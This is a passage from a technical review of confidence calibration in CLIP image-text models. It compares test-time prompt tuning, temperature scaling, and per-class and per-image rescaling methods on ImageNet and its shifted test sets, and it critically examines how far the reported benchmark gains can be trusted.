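Test-time tuning can also start from a prompt that CoOp has trained on ImageNet. On the ordinary benchmarks with ViT-B/16, Yoon and colleagues found an average ECE of 5.25 for the CoOp prompt alone, 18.1 after TPT and 9.75 with C-TPT. For a hand-written prompt, the corresponding values were 4.43, 11.6 and 5.13. TPT thus raises ECE more when it starts from the trained prompt, and C-TPT removes a smaller share of the increase.

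Later methods remove more of the calibration error that TPT adds. Starting from a CoOp prompt, Han and Hwang measured an error of 5.20 without test-time tuning, 18.58 with TPT, 9.95 with C-TPT, 7.80 with O-TPT and 6.96 with D-TPT, so all four methods left the model worse calibrated than the CoOp prompt alone.

CoCoOp behaves very differently. With ViT-B/16, its average ECE was 4.20 before tuning, 4.35 after TPT and 3.68 after C-TPT. TPT raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the tuning seems to have changed little. All of these results come from the ordinary benchmarks.

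### Whether wider dispersion raises or lowers confidence

C-TPT is based on the finding that widely spread text features are associated with good calibration. But in research on trained prompts, Wang, Li and Wei attribute CoOp's overconfidence on new classes to text features that have moved too far apart.

For prompts without test-time tuning, the two findings can both be true, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Text features that lie close together give an image similar logits for every class, which lowers confidence. Spreading them out tends to raise confidence, which improves calibration if the model is underconfident and worsens it if the model is overconfident.

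The five Caltech101 templates fit this account. Their average confidence rises steadily with angular distance, from 69.3% to 77.5%. Zero-shot ViT-B/16 is underconfident on that dataset. If ResNet-50 is too, the templates with widely spread features would have lower ECE because they make CLIP less underconfident.

A training experiment by Yoon and colleagues also fits, although it seems to contradict the work on trained prompts. Among 300 hand-written templates, those that spread ImageNet's classes widely tended to spread the classes of other datasets widely too, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Yoon and colleagues therefore added the dispersion term to CoOp's training on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and a weight of 1. Average dispersion over the 11 benchmarks rose from 0.54 to 0.71, and ECE fell from 6.98 to 5.83.

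More than two fifths of that improvement came from StanfordCars, where ECE fell from 7.27 to 1.79. The CoOp prompt was probably underconfident there, since TPT, which raises confidence, also lowered its ECE. Wider dispersion could have helped in the same way, by making the model more confident.

This explanation fails for test-time tuning. TPT leaves CLIP overconfident, so a term that raised confidence further would worsen calibration, but C-TPT lowers confidence. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, TPT gives 69.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.6, while C-TPT gives 68.5% and 3.15. If TPT's error is all overconfidence, C-TPT reduced average confidence from 79.6% to at most 71.7%.

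Greater dispersion can go with lower confidence because dispersion measures the spread of the text features in every direction, while an image's logits depend only on the spread along its own image feature. For example, two classes whose text features have cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 with the image feature give 88% confidence whether those text features lie 10° or 90° apart.

The optimiser could also explain the reduced overconfidence. AdamW largely fixes the length of TPT's single step, so adding a loss term mainly changes the step's direction. With a large λ, more of the prompt's 2,048 numbers move in the direction that increases dispersion, and fewer in the direction that lowers entropy. Almost any strong second term could therefore reduce overconfidence, whatever its effect on the text features.

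The D-TPT results support this reading. The D-TPT penalty is zero only when all the numbers in a text feature are equal. Only two unit-length vectors meet that condition, one with all positive numbers and one with all negative numbers. Fully minimizing the penalty would therefore make most classes identical, the opposite of what C-TPT aims for. One tuning step stays far from that limit, and Han and Hwang found about the same dispersion as under TPT, with a narrower range of logits. Yet D-TPT was better calibrated than C-TPT on the shifted sets with both encoders.

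Weakening the entropy step can't fully explain the drop in ECE, since C-TPT kept 2.4 of TPT's 2.7 points of accuracy gain on the shifted sets in the ViT-B/16 tests by Yoon and colleagues. A useful control would replace the dispersion term with an arbitrary one of equal strength, because an equal drop in ECE would show that dispersion was not the cause.

The criticism of O-TPT by Fillioux and colleagues adds a distinction between the average spread of class text features and the gap between similar classes. Confidence depends mainly on the few classes nearest to the image. Pushing two similar classes apart can widen the logit gap between them, while pushing apart a dog and an aeroplane has little effect. The average spread in C-TPT can therefore rise without much effect on confidence, and a rule that targets the closest pairs can still cause the overconfidence that Wang, Li and Wei describe.

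Fillioux and colleagues try to prove the point with a lower limit on confidence:

$$\text{confidence} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp(-100\,(1-\mu))}$$

Here *K* is the number of classes and μ is the cosine between the text features of the two most similar classes. With ten classes, lowering μ from 0.97 to 0.95 raises this lower limit on confidence from 69% to 94%. The paper states the limit for every image, but its proof assumes that the image feature coincides with the text feature of the predicted class, and CLIP's image and text features lie far apart. The limit doesn't hold in general, because an image equally close to all ten text features gets 10% confidence however far apart those features are.

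Their experiments are better evidence, but mixed. On EuroSAT with ViT-L/14, ECE was 17.7 for O-TPT and 3.2 for SoC, and O-TPT was most overconfident when it confused classes that were already similar in CLIP. A second gradient step raised average ECE on the ordinary benchmarks from 7.7 to 10.8 for O-TPT but only from 5.4 to 6.6 for SoC. EuroSAT alone accounts for more than half of SoC's one-step advantage. Without it, the one-step averages are 6.8 for O-TPT and 5.6 for SoC.

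The ImageNet results suggest that separating similar classes is not the main cause of O-TPT's overconfidence. If it were, SoC's advantage should have been largest where similar classes are most common. ImageNet's classes include more than 100 breeds of dog, yet O-TPT had the lower error there, 5.5 against 7.2 for SoC. SoC was better by only 0.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and 0.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, which use the same 1,000 classes, but by 3.5 points on ImageNet-A, which has only 200.

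A-TPT is also hard to reconcile with the criticism. It concentrates on separating the closest pair of classes, where SoC pushes less, yet Ahamed and colleagues report that it too has lower average calibration error than O-TPT. Both methods can improve on O-TPT if the strength of the added term matters more than which classes it separates.

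## Rescaling confidence after adaptation

Calibration losses and dispersion terms change the prompt, so they can also change the predictions. Post-hoc methods instead divide the model's logits by a positive number *T*. This leaves the predicted class the same, so the model keeps whatever accuracy it gained from training or test-time tuning. To choose *T*, some methods use labelled photographs or class names, and others use zero-shot CLIP's prediction for the same image.

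### A temperature from ImageNet

Temperature scaling normally needs labelled images from the target task, which a user of zero-shot CLIP doesn't have. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) proposed fitting *T* once per CLIP model on ImageNet, with the prompt "a photo of {}", and reusing it for other datasets and prompts. They tested open versions of CLIP on SUN397 (scenes) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (very small photographs), with several prompts for each. The table gives average ECE for four of their nine models.

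| Model | Training data | No correction | *T* from ImageNet | *T* from the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.65 | 2.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |

The temperature borrowed from another task improved calibration for all nine models, though one from the test task was always better. For a given model, the best *T* hardly depended on the prompt or the dataset, even though the number of classes ranged from 10 to 1,000. It was about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, equivalent to reducing the logit scale from 100 to about 65 and 74. These models were evidently overconfident because their logit scale was too large, which a single temperature per model can correct. All the test images were photographs, so these results may not hold for other kinds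 of images.

Tu and colleagues tested 35 vision-language models on shifted images and found that a temperature fitted on ImageNet photographs also lowered the average calibration error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ECE levelled off with 40 to 50 labelled images for fitting, too few to include most of ImageNet's classes. Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10 or on DomainNet's photographs also lowered ECE on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

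They even calibrated the models without real images. GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each class, the image generator Stable Diffusion turned them into pictures, and one picture per class served as the calibration data. On four groups of classes from ImageNet-Sketch, this lowered the models' average ECE from about 17 points to 7. Much of that gain must come from models that were already badly calibrated, since OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has an ECE of only about 5 on the full ImageNet-Sketch set.

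Tu and colleagues found earlier that a temperature fitted on ImageNet lowered CLIP's calibration error on ImageNet-A too, but did not clearly help ordinary classifiers there. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports the same result. In both studies, zero-shot CLIP was also better calibrated after scaling than fine-tuned versions of CLIP. That ranking is based on the average cross-entropy over the test images, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

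For trained prompts the evidence is thinner. Tu and colleagues took a temperature found with one hand-written prompt and applied it to MaPLe and to PromptSRC, a method that keeps its trained prompts close to zero-shot CLIP:

| ECE before → after | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 1.59 → 1.65 | 3.64 → 0.73 | 2.64 → 0.73 |
| PromptSRC | 1.75 → 1.73 | 3.23 → 0.71 | 3.28 → 0.71 |

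For each method, the corrected values for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are identical. Two different test sets are unlikely to match exactly twice, so one of the columns is probably a copying error. If so, the remaining results show a large improvement on only one of these two sets, and no real difference from the temperature on ImageNet-V2.

Yoon and colleagues tried the same idea on TPT. They fitted *T* to TPT's logits on the whole labelled ImageNet test set and reused it on the specialised datasets and the shifted sets. This lowered TPT's calibration error, but C-TPT had a lower error on most datasets and on average.

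### Why one number can fail

The two-class case shows what a shared temperature requires. If every image in a set has the same logit gap *g* and the model is right on a share *a* of them, its confidence equals its accuracy when

$$T = \frac{g}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

Suppose tuning has widened the gap to 3 on every image, for a confidence of 95%. A temperature of 1.5 suits the photographs in this made-up example, but not the other two sets:

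| Images | Accuracy | *T* needed | Confidence with *T* = 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 88% | 1.5 | 88% | Calibrated |
| Sketches | 73% | 3.0 | 88% | 15 points overconfident |
| Renditions | 95% | 1.0 | 88% | 7 points underconfident |

The same temperature would suit the sketches if their logit gap were 1.5 instead of 3, because dividing that gap by the temperature of 1.5 would give 73% confidence. A fitted temperature therefore still works on shifted images when the logit gap shrinks to match the drop in accuracy.

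Jiang and colleagues' results for DLAE, the test-time method that adjusts logits, are close to the hypothetical case. A fitted temperature lowered DLAE's ECE by 13 to 19 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, but only from 7.47 to 7.34 on ImageNet-R. Confidence on ImageNet-R must also have dropped, so the model probably went from about 7 points overconfident to about 7 points underconfident. ECE on ImageNet-A was still 21.5 after scaling. A higher temperature would have reduced it there but raised it on ImageNet-R.

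Wang and colleagues demonstrated the conflict for a change of classes. They fitted one temperature for CoOp on the trained classes and another on the new ones, and measured average ECE over 11 datasets:

| Temperature fitted on | ECE, trained classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*T* = 1) | 2.95 | 13.84 |
| Trained classes | 2.57 | 12.95 |
| New classes | 13.05 | 7.56 |

Rescaling worked less well for KgCoOp, which is underconfident on trained classes. The fitted *T* is therefore below 1, which raises confidence on all classes. Average ECE fell from 5.83 to 2.80 on trained classes but rose from 4.36 to 8.49 on new ones.

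The same could happen with new images. A KgCoOp prompt that is underconfident on ImageNet photographs would get a *T* below 1, which would raise its confidence and worsen any overconfidence on ImageNet-A. Fitting a temperature on ImageNet could then give worse calibration on ImageNet-A than leaving the logits unscaled.

### A temperature for each class

Distance-aware calibration (DAC), the method of Wang and colleagues, gives each new class its own temperature. It builds on their finding that CoOp is most confident about new classes whose text features lie far from those of the trained classes. For a new class *c*, let *d<sub>c</sub>* be the average distance from its text feature to the five nearest trained classes under the hand-written prompt, and *d′<sub>c</sub>* the same distance under the learned prompt. If the model predicts class *c*, DAC divides all the logits of that image by

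$$T_c = \exp(d'_c - d_c)$$

If training has increased the distance between a class and its neighbours from 0.5 to 0.8, *T* is 1.35. A logit gap of 2 then shrinks to 1.48, and confidence drops from 88% to 81%. DAC calculates *T* from class names alone, so it needs no images of the new classes.

DAC lowered CoOp's average ECE on new classes from 13.84 to 7.00, and MaPLe's from 5.77 to 4.61. KgCoOp's barely changed, from 4.36 to 4.32. This is expected from the formula, since KgCoOp's penalty keeps text features near their original positions, so *T* stays close to 1.

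DAC has no effect on the four shifted sets. Wang and colleagues fix its scaling factor at 1 for trained classes, and a prompt trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes has already seen every class in these sets. Dropping that rule wouldn't help much, because the temperature would still depend only on the predicted class. A photograph and a sketch that the model both labels "goldfish" would get the same correction, even if the label is much less reliable for sketches.

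DAC could apply if a prompt trained on half of the ImageNet classes were tested on sketches of all of them, but it would correct for the unfamiliar class names, not for the sketches. It doesn't apply to TPT with a hand-written prompt, because there are no trained classes to measure distances from.

Wang and colleagues also tested density-ratio calibration, an older method that accounts for how close a test image is to a set of held-out images, and so could in principle treat sketches differently from photographs. On new ImageNet classes, it lowered CoOp's ECE from 10.69 to 8.08 but raised ECE for most of the other prompt methods. Inference took 15.88 seconds instead of 0.12.

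### Restoring the logit range of each image

A temperature can also vary from image to image. SaLS (sample-adaptive logit scaling) is the rescaling that Murugesan and colleagues applied to CoOp to test their logit-range explanation. For each image it divides the adapted logits *z* by

$$T = \frac{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}{z^{0}_{\max} - z^{0}_{\min}}$$

where *z*<sup>0</sup> are zero-shot CLIP's logits for that image. If adaptation has doubled the range, *T* is 2. SaLS needs no labels, and unlike DAC it responds to the image.

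SaLS removed most of the calibration error that training had added to CoOp on the shifted sets, but it helps test-time methods much less. Jiang and colleagues found that, with ViT-B/16, SaLS lowered average ECE on the shifted sets from 12.09 to 9.97 for TPT and from 28.47 to 25.10 for TPS, which moves the text features directly. After SaLS, TPT's logit ranges almost exactly matched those of zero-shot CLIP, but its calibration error was still twice as high.

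The entropy gradient may explain this. Its size for each class is proportional to that class's probability, so TPT's single step mostly affects the few leading classes and has almost no direct effect on the lowest logit. Confidence can therefore rise a lot while the logit range hardly changes. CoOp trains on 16,000 images, and each class is the correct answer for some of them, so there is more opportunity for the range to widen.

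### Restoring the entropy of each image

Jiang and colleagues replace the range with entropy, which takes every class into account. Their method, zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration (ZAEC), follows from their finding that test-time adaptation often makes a prediction more certain without changing it. ZAEC compares the entropy of the adapted prediction *p* with that of the zero-shot prediction *p*<sup>0</sup> for the same image and sets

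$$T = \begin{cases} \text{the smallest } t \ge 1 \text{ with } H\bigl(\text{softmax}(z/t)\bigr) = H(p^0) & \text{if } H(p) < H(p^0) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A more certain prediction gets its zero-shot entropy back, and any other prediction stays as it is. The search for *t* is simple because entropy always rises with temperature:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{t^3}$$

Here Var(*z*) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the class probabilities at temperature *t*. It is positive unless all logits are equal, so bisection can find the right value of *t*. ZAEC needs the zero-shot logits for each image, which TPT already computes when it classifies the original image with the starting prompt before tuning.

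In the following made-up example, zero-shot CLIP gives three classes logits of 27, 25 and 20. The other rows are possible predictions for the same image after adaptation.

| Prediction | Logits | Entropy | Confidence | After SaLS | After ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 27, 25, 20 | 0.37 | 88% | – | – |
| Everything doubled | 34, 30, 20 | 0.09 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Runner-up pushed down | 27, 23.5, 20 | 0.14 | 97% | 97% | 89% |
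| Less certain | 27, 25.5, 20 | 0.48 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

When adaptation doubles every difference between the logits, both methods set *T* = 2 and recover the zero-shot confidence exactly. In the next row, the logit range is still 7, so SaLS changes nothing, while ZAEC sets *T* = 1.57. The last prediction has become less certain, and ZAEC does not change it.

Restoring entropy doesn't quite restore confidence. In this example, the leading class ends at 89% rather than 88%. A temperature above 1 moves probability to all the weaker classes, so the third class rises from 0.1% to 1%. This adds entropy, and the total reaches its target before the leading class has fallen far enough.

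### Results on the shifted sets

Jiang and colleagues compared the corrections on TPT with ViT-B/16. Accuracy is the same in every row except the first.

| ECE | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.14 | 4.87 | 8.33 | 3.54 | 4.97 |
| TPT, uncorrected | 11.58 | 15.60 | 16.74 | 4.43 | 12.09 |
| With SaLS | 9.67 | 13.77 | 13.95 | 2.49 | 9.97 |
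| With a fitted temperature | 6.31 | 8.50 | 10.52 | 1.62 | 6.74 |
| With ZAEC | 4.21 | 6.92 | 8.19 | 3.24 | 5.64 |

ZAEC removes about nine tenths of the error that TPT added, and it keeps TPT's gain of 2.6 points in accuracy. Its average of 5.64 is close to the 5.82 that Yoon and colleagues measured for C-TPT with the same encoder. But C-TPT works by changing the prompt, whereas ZAEC also works with methods that tune no prompt:

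| Average shifted ECE | Uncorrected | SaLS | Fitted temperature | ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | 28.47 | 25.10 | 14.14 | 8.19 |
| TDA | 10.93 | 9.33 | 7.05 | 5.59 |
| DPE | 22.37 | 18.09 | 10.80 | 6.68 |
| DLAE | 21.47 | 16.69 | 10.26 | 6.67 |

ZAEC has the lowest average for every method, and Jiang and colleagues report the same ranking with ResNet-50. No combination gets as low as zero-shot CLIP's 4.97, although all of these methods are more accurate.

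Part of the remaining error probably arises because ZAEC restores entropy but not confidence. If all of the error on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A is overconfidence, TPT's average confidence after ZAEC is still 3 to 4 points above zero-shot CLIP's on each dataset. TPT's accuracy is only 2 to 4 points higher, so this gain at most offsets the extra confidence.

Most of ZAEC's benefit comes from its entropy target, and little from its one-sided rule. Over ImageNet and the four shifted sets, TPT's average ECE was 11.60 without correction and 5.16 with ZAEC. Matching the zero-shot entropy on every image, including those whose predictions had become less certain, gave 5.29. Jiang and colleagues also tried restoring only a quarter, half or three quarters of the lost entropy. They tested this only on ImageNet-V2 and a set of textures, where ECE fell with each increase up to full restoration.

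The comparison with a fitted temperature is less conclusive. Jiang and colleagues call that temperature "source-fitted", but the main text of their paper doesn't name the source data. They probably fitted it on a dataset other than ImageNet, or to the predictions of a model other than TPT. A fit to TPT's own ImageNet predictions should leave little error on ImageNet, yet ECE there only fell from 9.64 to 5.17. When Wang and colleagues fitted temperatures for seven prompt methods on held-out images of the trained ImageNet classes, this left an ECE between 1.2 and 1.9.

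A better fit might have changed the ranking. If a higher temperature removed the remaining 5.17 points of overconfidence on ImageNet and lowered confidence by as much on each shifted set, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the shifted sets would be between 3.3 and 4.2 points, depending on whether the scaled model is overconfident or underconfident on ImageNet-R. ECE can be larger than this gap, so the calculation doesn't prove that a fitted temperature would change the ranking, but 6.74 may understate what one labelled source set can achieve. Yoon and colleagues did fit *T* to TPT's ImageNet predictions and still found C-TPT better on average, though their average also includes the specialised datasets.

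With TDA, which adjusts predictions using stored features of earlier images, ZAEC's lead over the fitted temperature depends on ImageNet-R alone, where the fitted temperature raises TDA's ECE from 1.50 to 10.95. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, the fitted temperature has slightly lower ECE than ZAEC, with an average of 5.75 against 5.96.

### Where zero-shot confidence is a poor anchor

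ZAEC also worsens TDA's calibration on ImageNet-R, though by less. It brings back the underconfidence that zero-shot ViT-B/16 probably has there, which raises TDA's ECE from 1.50 to 4.48. SaLS, the weaker correction, raises it only to 2.05.

Caltech101 is a clearer case. Zero-shot CLIP is known to be underconfident there, and DPE's added confidence had lowered ECE from the zero-shot level of 5.07 to 1.69. ZAEC removed that added confidence, and ECE rose to 5.38. This is slightly above the zero-shot level because DPE had also raised accuracy from 93.3% to 95.7%, which left the original level of confidence even further below accuracy.

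With ViT-B/16, ZAEC raised ECE in 12 of the 75 combinations of five methods and 15 datasets. In 11 of those, the adapted model's ECE was already below 4, so there was little to correct. Most involve datasets on which CLIP is right at least 75% of the time, such as Caltech101, pets and food. Only one of the 12, TDA on ImageNet-R, involves a shifted dataset.

Large accuracy gains can leave the model underconfident even when the zero-shot anchor is well calibrated. If zero-shot CLIP is calibrated at 60% on some set of images and adaptation raises accuracy to 70%, holding confidence at 60% makes the model 10 points underconfident. ZAEC can't correct this because it never uses a *T* below 1 and never measures accuracy. It also treats changed predictions the same as unchanged ones. When adaptation corrects a wrong answer, the new answer gets the entropy of the old one, although the views that justified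 the change may also justify higher confidence.

The quality of the anchor also depends on the prompt and the underlying model. Averaging four templates nearly doubled zero-shot ViT-B/16's ECE on ImageNet-Sketch, so that ensemble's entropy would be a worse target than entropy from "a photo of a". Some versions of CLIP are poorly calibrated even before adaptation, such as the ResNet-50 trained on YFCC15M, which has an average ECE of almost 27.

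Jiang and colleagues suggest adaptive anchors as future work for cases where zero-shot CLIP is underconfident. For a model that is overconfident before adaptation, a simpler fix is to divide its zero-shot logits by a temperature fitted on ImageNet before computing the entropy target. A few dozen labelled photographs should be enough to fit that temperature.

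## How far the reported gains can be trusted

Papers on calibration usually rank methods by their average ECE over the four shifted sets. That ranking can change with the weight of each set in the average, the strength of a loss term and the list of classes.

### One test set behind the average

In measurements by Yoon and colleagues, ImageNet-A accounts for 71% of ResNet-50's summed zero-shot ECE (21.3 of 29.85 points) and 43% of ViT-B/16's (8.61 of 20.15). A plain average gives ImageNet-A a quarter of the weight, although it is the smallest of the four sets, with less than 8% of the images.

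If ImageNet-A is left out, ResNet-50 becomes better calibrated than ViT-B/16. Weighting each set by its size has the same effect, with averages of 4.22 for ResNet-50 and 4.61 for ViT-B/16. But this weighting has its own problem, because sketches then make up more than half of the average.

The ranking of test-time methods is just as sensitive. These are the ResNet-50 results from Han and Hwang, with ImageNet-A separated from the rest:

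| ECE, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 21.24 | 2.51 | 7.19 |
| TPT | 31.50 | 12.25 | 17.06 |
| C-TPT | 22.77 | 4.39 | 8.99 |
| O-TPT | 24.30 | 3.86 | 8.97 |
| D-TPT | 19.93 | 4.09 | 8.05 |

D-TPT has the lowest overall average ECE of the tuned methods only because of ImageNet-A. On the other three sets, O-TPT does slightly better, and all four tuned methods are worse than zero-shot CLIP. With ViT-B/16, most of D-TPT's lead over O-TPT comes from ImageNet-Sketch, where its ECE is 2.47 against 6.96. On ImageNet-R, O-TPT does better, with 1.99 against 3.85.

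### Two results for the same method

C-TPT with ResNet-50 has an average ECE of 12.1 on the shifted sets in its own paper and 8.99 in Han and Hwang's rerun. The gap of 3.1 points is more than three times the difference between the best and worst of C-TPT, O-TPT and D-TPT in that rerun. Random variation can't explain it, since both papers report standard deviations below 0.2 points between runs for this method and encoder. The other figures in the two papers agree well:

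| ECE, ResNet-50 | Yoon and colleagues | Han and Hwang |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, shifted sets | 7.46 | 7.19 |
| TPT, shifted sets | 16.7 | 17.06 |
| C-TPT, shifted sets | 12.1 | 8.99 |
| C-TPT, ImageNet | 3.01 | 3.02 |
| C-TPT, 11 ordinary benchmarks | 6.20 | 6.20 |

The two papers agree on ordinary images but differ on shifted ones, most likely because they used different values of λ, the weight of C-TPT's dispersion term. Yoon and colleagues lowered λ from 50 to 20 for the shifted sets. Han and Hwang don't state the value they used, but keeping it at 50 throughout would explain the pattern. It would also be consistent with the rerun's lower accuracy on the shifted sets, 41.8% against the original 42.8%.

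The C-TPT paper's discussion of its limitations weakens this explanation, because it gives a weight of 50 for all tests, which contradicts the main text. But if both teams had used 50 everywhere, it would be hard to explain why their results match on ImageNet but differ by 2.6 to 3.4 points on every shifted set.

Raising the weight λ in C-TPT lowers ECE but also lowers accuracy, as Yoon and colleagues show for flowers, cars and human actions. Each published result uses one setting of this trade-off, so a comparison at a single weight can favour either method.

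With ResNet-50, D-TPT's 42.9% accuracy and ECE of 8.05 are better than both published C-TPT results, the original and the rerun, so its advantage doesn't depend on which is used. The choice matters more with ViT-B/16, where D-TPT's 57.9% accuracy is 0.4 points below C-TPT's in the rerun (58.3%) and 1.7 points below the original (59.6%). D-TPT's ECE of 3.83 is still better than C-TPT's 5.42 in the rerun and 5.82 in the original. Based on the original result, a user who cares about accuracy could reasonably prefer C-TPT.

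### Choosing a weight without labels from the target

Test-time tuning is meant for images without labels, but checking whether a weight improves calibration requires labels. Yoon and colleagues used labels from the validation sets of several datasets, and they call a fixed weight a pragmatic first step. They explain only the weight of 50, so it is unclear how they chose 20 for the shifted sets. If they compared several weights on those sets, their results there would be too optimistic.

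Han and Hwang use the same weight, 100,000, for every dataset and both encoders, so they didn't tune it separately for each test set. But they don't explain how they chose the number, and they try other values only on textures and flowers.

Prompt training uses labelled ImageNet photographs, so choosing a weight is easier in principle. Sharifdeen and colleagues instead searched for TCPT's weights on Caltech101 and on food and texture datasets, measuring ECE on both the trained and the new classes. The search therefore used labels for classes that are supposed to be unknown, and the same three datasets count towards the paper's main averages. Average ECE ranged from 3.83 to 6.98 across the six settings they tried for the margin term, which is a larger difference than that between most of the competing methods.

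The older losses, ZS-Norm and Penalty, used the settings recommended in the original paper, whereas TCPT used weights fitted to part of the benchmark. This could make TCPT's advantage look larger than it is.

Ahamed and colleagues searched for M-PFT's two weights on three of their 15 datasets. They report stable ECE when the min-max weight is between 0.4 and 1.0 and the anchor weight is between 0.5 and 1.4. The chosen values, 0.4 and 1.4, are at the edges of those ranges, so slightly lowering the first or raising the second would move it outside the range they describe as stable.

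A cleaner procedure would be to choose all weights for the new method and its competitors on ImageNet photographs, then apply them unchanged to the shifted sets. Publishing accuracy and ECE for a range of weights would also let readers compare methods at equal accuracy.

### Class halves that do not differ

Sharifdeen and colleagues give two tables for the shifted sets, one for base classes and one for novel classes. The two should cover different images, but their accuracies are almost identical:

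| Accuracy (%) | MaPLe, base | MaPLe, novel | TCPT, base | TCPT, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.7 | 70.5 | 76.7 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.35 | 67.36 | 67.19 | 67.20 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.35 | 53.36 | 53.15 | 53.21 |
| ImageNet-A | 68.31 | 68.31 | 67.86 | 67.86 |
| ImageNet-R | 85.22 | 85.22 | 85.28 | 85.28 |

In the ImageNet row, calculated from averages that Ahamed and colleagues report, MaPLe's accuracy differs by about 6 points between the halves of a real split.

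The close match in the other rows is unlikely to be a coincidence. Each half of ImageNet-V2 contains about 5,000 images, so even if the halves were equally hard, their accuracies would typically differ by almost a point by chance. Instead, the accuracies agree to within 0.06 points on two sets and match exactly on two more, which suggests that both tables describe the same images. The ECE values are similarly close, except on sketches, where they differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The claim that TCPT improves calibration on both halves therefore rests on a single result.

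Sharifdeen and colleagues don't say in their supplement which classes these images belong to. Ahamed and colleagues list the class split for 11 datasets but leave out the shifted sets. The only hint is MaPLe's unusually high accuracy, which suggests a shortened list of classes.

The zero-shot row doesn't seem to use that shorter list. Ahamed and colleagues' zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A are within 0.1 points of those Yoon and colleagues report on the full lists. If MaPLe chose among fewer classes, much of its apparent gain over zero-shot CLIP, including the 20.5 points on ImageNet-A, comes from an easier task.

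There is also a small error in the average zero-shot accuracy, which is listed as 60.52% for both base and novel classes. The average includes ImageNet itself, where zero-shot CLIP scores 72.40% on the base half and 68.14% on the novel half, so the novel-class average should be lower, at about 59.7%. The average ECE does change, from 3.92 to 4.03, which is about as much as expected from the difference between ImageNet's two halves. The base-class accuracy was probably copied into the novel-class row by mistake.

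The training protocol is another reason for doubt. Ahamed and colleagues describe training the prompt on 8,000 images from 500 of ImageNet's classes. If they tested that prompt on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-V2, half of the class names would be new to it, and the result would reflect the change in classes as well as the change in images. If they tested it only on the 500 trained classes, the test would isolate the effect of the change in images, but the model would have only half as many classes to choose from.

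The published tables don't show which of these happened, but the class lists in the evaluation code could. Until someone checks them, it is reasonable to compare MaPLe, TCPT and M-PFT with each other if all three used the same list, but not with zero-shot CLIP or with results from other papers.

### Other measures of calibration error

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Adaptive ECE instead puts the same number of images in each bin, so that no bin is nearly empty. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the gap in the worst bin. Han and Hwang report all three, averaged here over the shifted sets:

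| | ViT-B/16 ECE | ViT-B/16 adaptive ECE | ViT-B/16 MCE | ResNet-50 ECE | ResNet-50 adaptive ECE | ResNet-50 MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 4.93 | 4.90 | 10.54 | 7.19 | 7.13 | 18.66 |
| TPT | 11.77 | 11.74 | 21.72 | 17.06 | 17.05 | 32.21 |
| C-TPT | 5.42 | 5.45 | 12.11 | 8.99 | 8.97 | 21.52 |
| O-TPT | 5.14 | 5.17 | 11.33 | 8.97 | 9.00 | 21.36 |
| D-TPT | 3.83 | 3.85 | 9.59 | 8.05 | 8.07 | 20.43 |

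Adaptive ECE is within 0.06 points of ordinary ECE in every row, so the position of the bins hardly affects these results. The agreement also helps with a question that ECE can't answer directly, whether errors in different bins point the same way. If every bin is overconfident, the absolute values drop out:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{m}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_k) - \text{acc}(B_k)\bigr) = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

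If the errors in all bins have the same sign, ECE is the same for any choice of bins. On ImageNet-A with ResNet-50, ECE and adaptive ECE are identical to two decimals for zero-shot CLIP (21.24), TPT (31.50), C-TPT (22.77) and O-TPT (24.30). On ImageNet-Sketch they are identical for zero-shot CLIP with both encoders. These matches support the same-sign assumption, used above to estimate how much tuning raises confidence. On ImageNet-V2 the two measures differ for zero-shot ResNet-50, at 3.38 and 3.07, so some of its bins probably err in the opposite direction. Papers could make this inference unnecessary by reporting average confidence alongside accuracy.

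MCE shows the same overall pattern but is much noisier. Its standard deviation between runs is 0.5 to 2 points for the tuned methods, about as large as the differences between C-TPT, O-TPT and D-TPT. A few images can also determine its value. On Caltech101, zero-shot ViT-B/16 has an MCE of 90.67 but an ECE of only 5.02, so the worst bin holds at most 5.5% of the images and may hold just one or two.

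Sharifdeen and colleagues report adaptive error and MCE for TCPT only on ten ordinary datasets. Their MCE values can't follow the usual definition, under which MCE is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin and so can't be smaller than ECE, the average gap. For CoOp on trained classes, they give an average MCE of 2.40, while Ahamed and colleagues give an ECE of 6.82 for the same setting. The code may have multiplied each gap by its bin's share of the images before taking the maximum.

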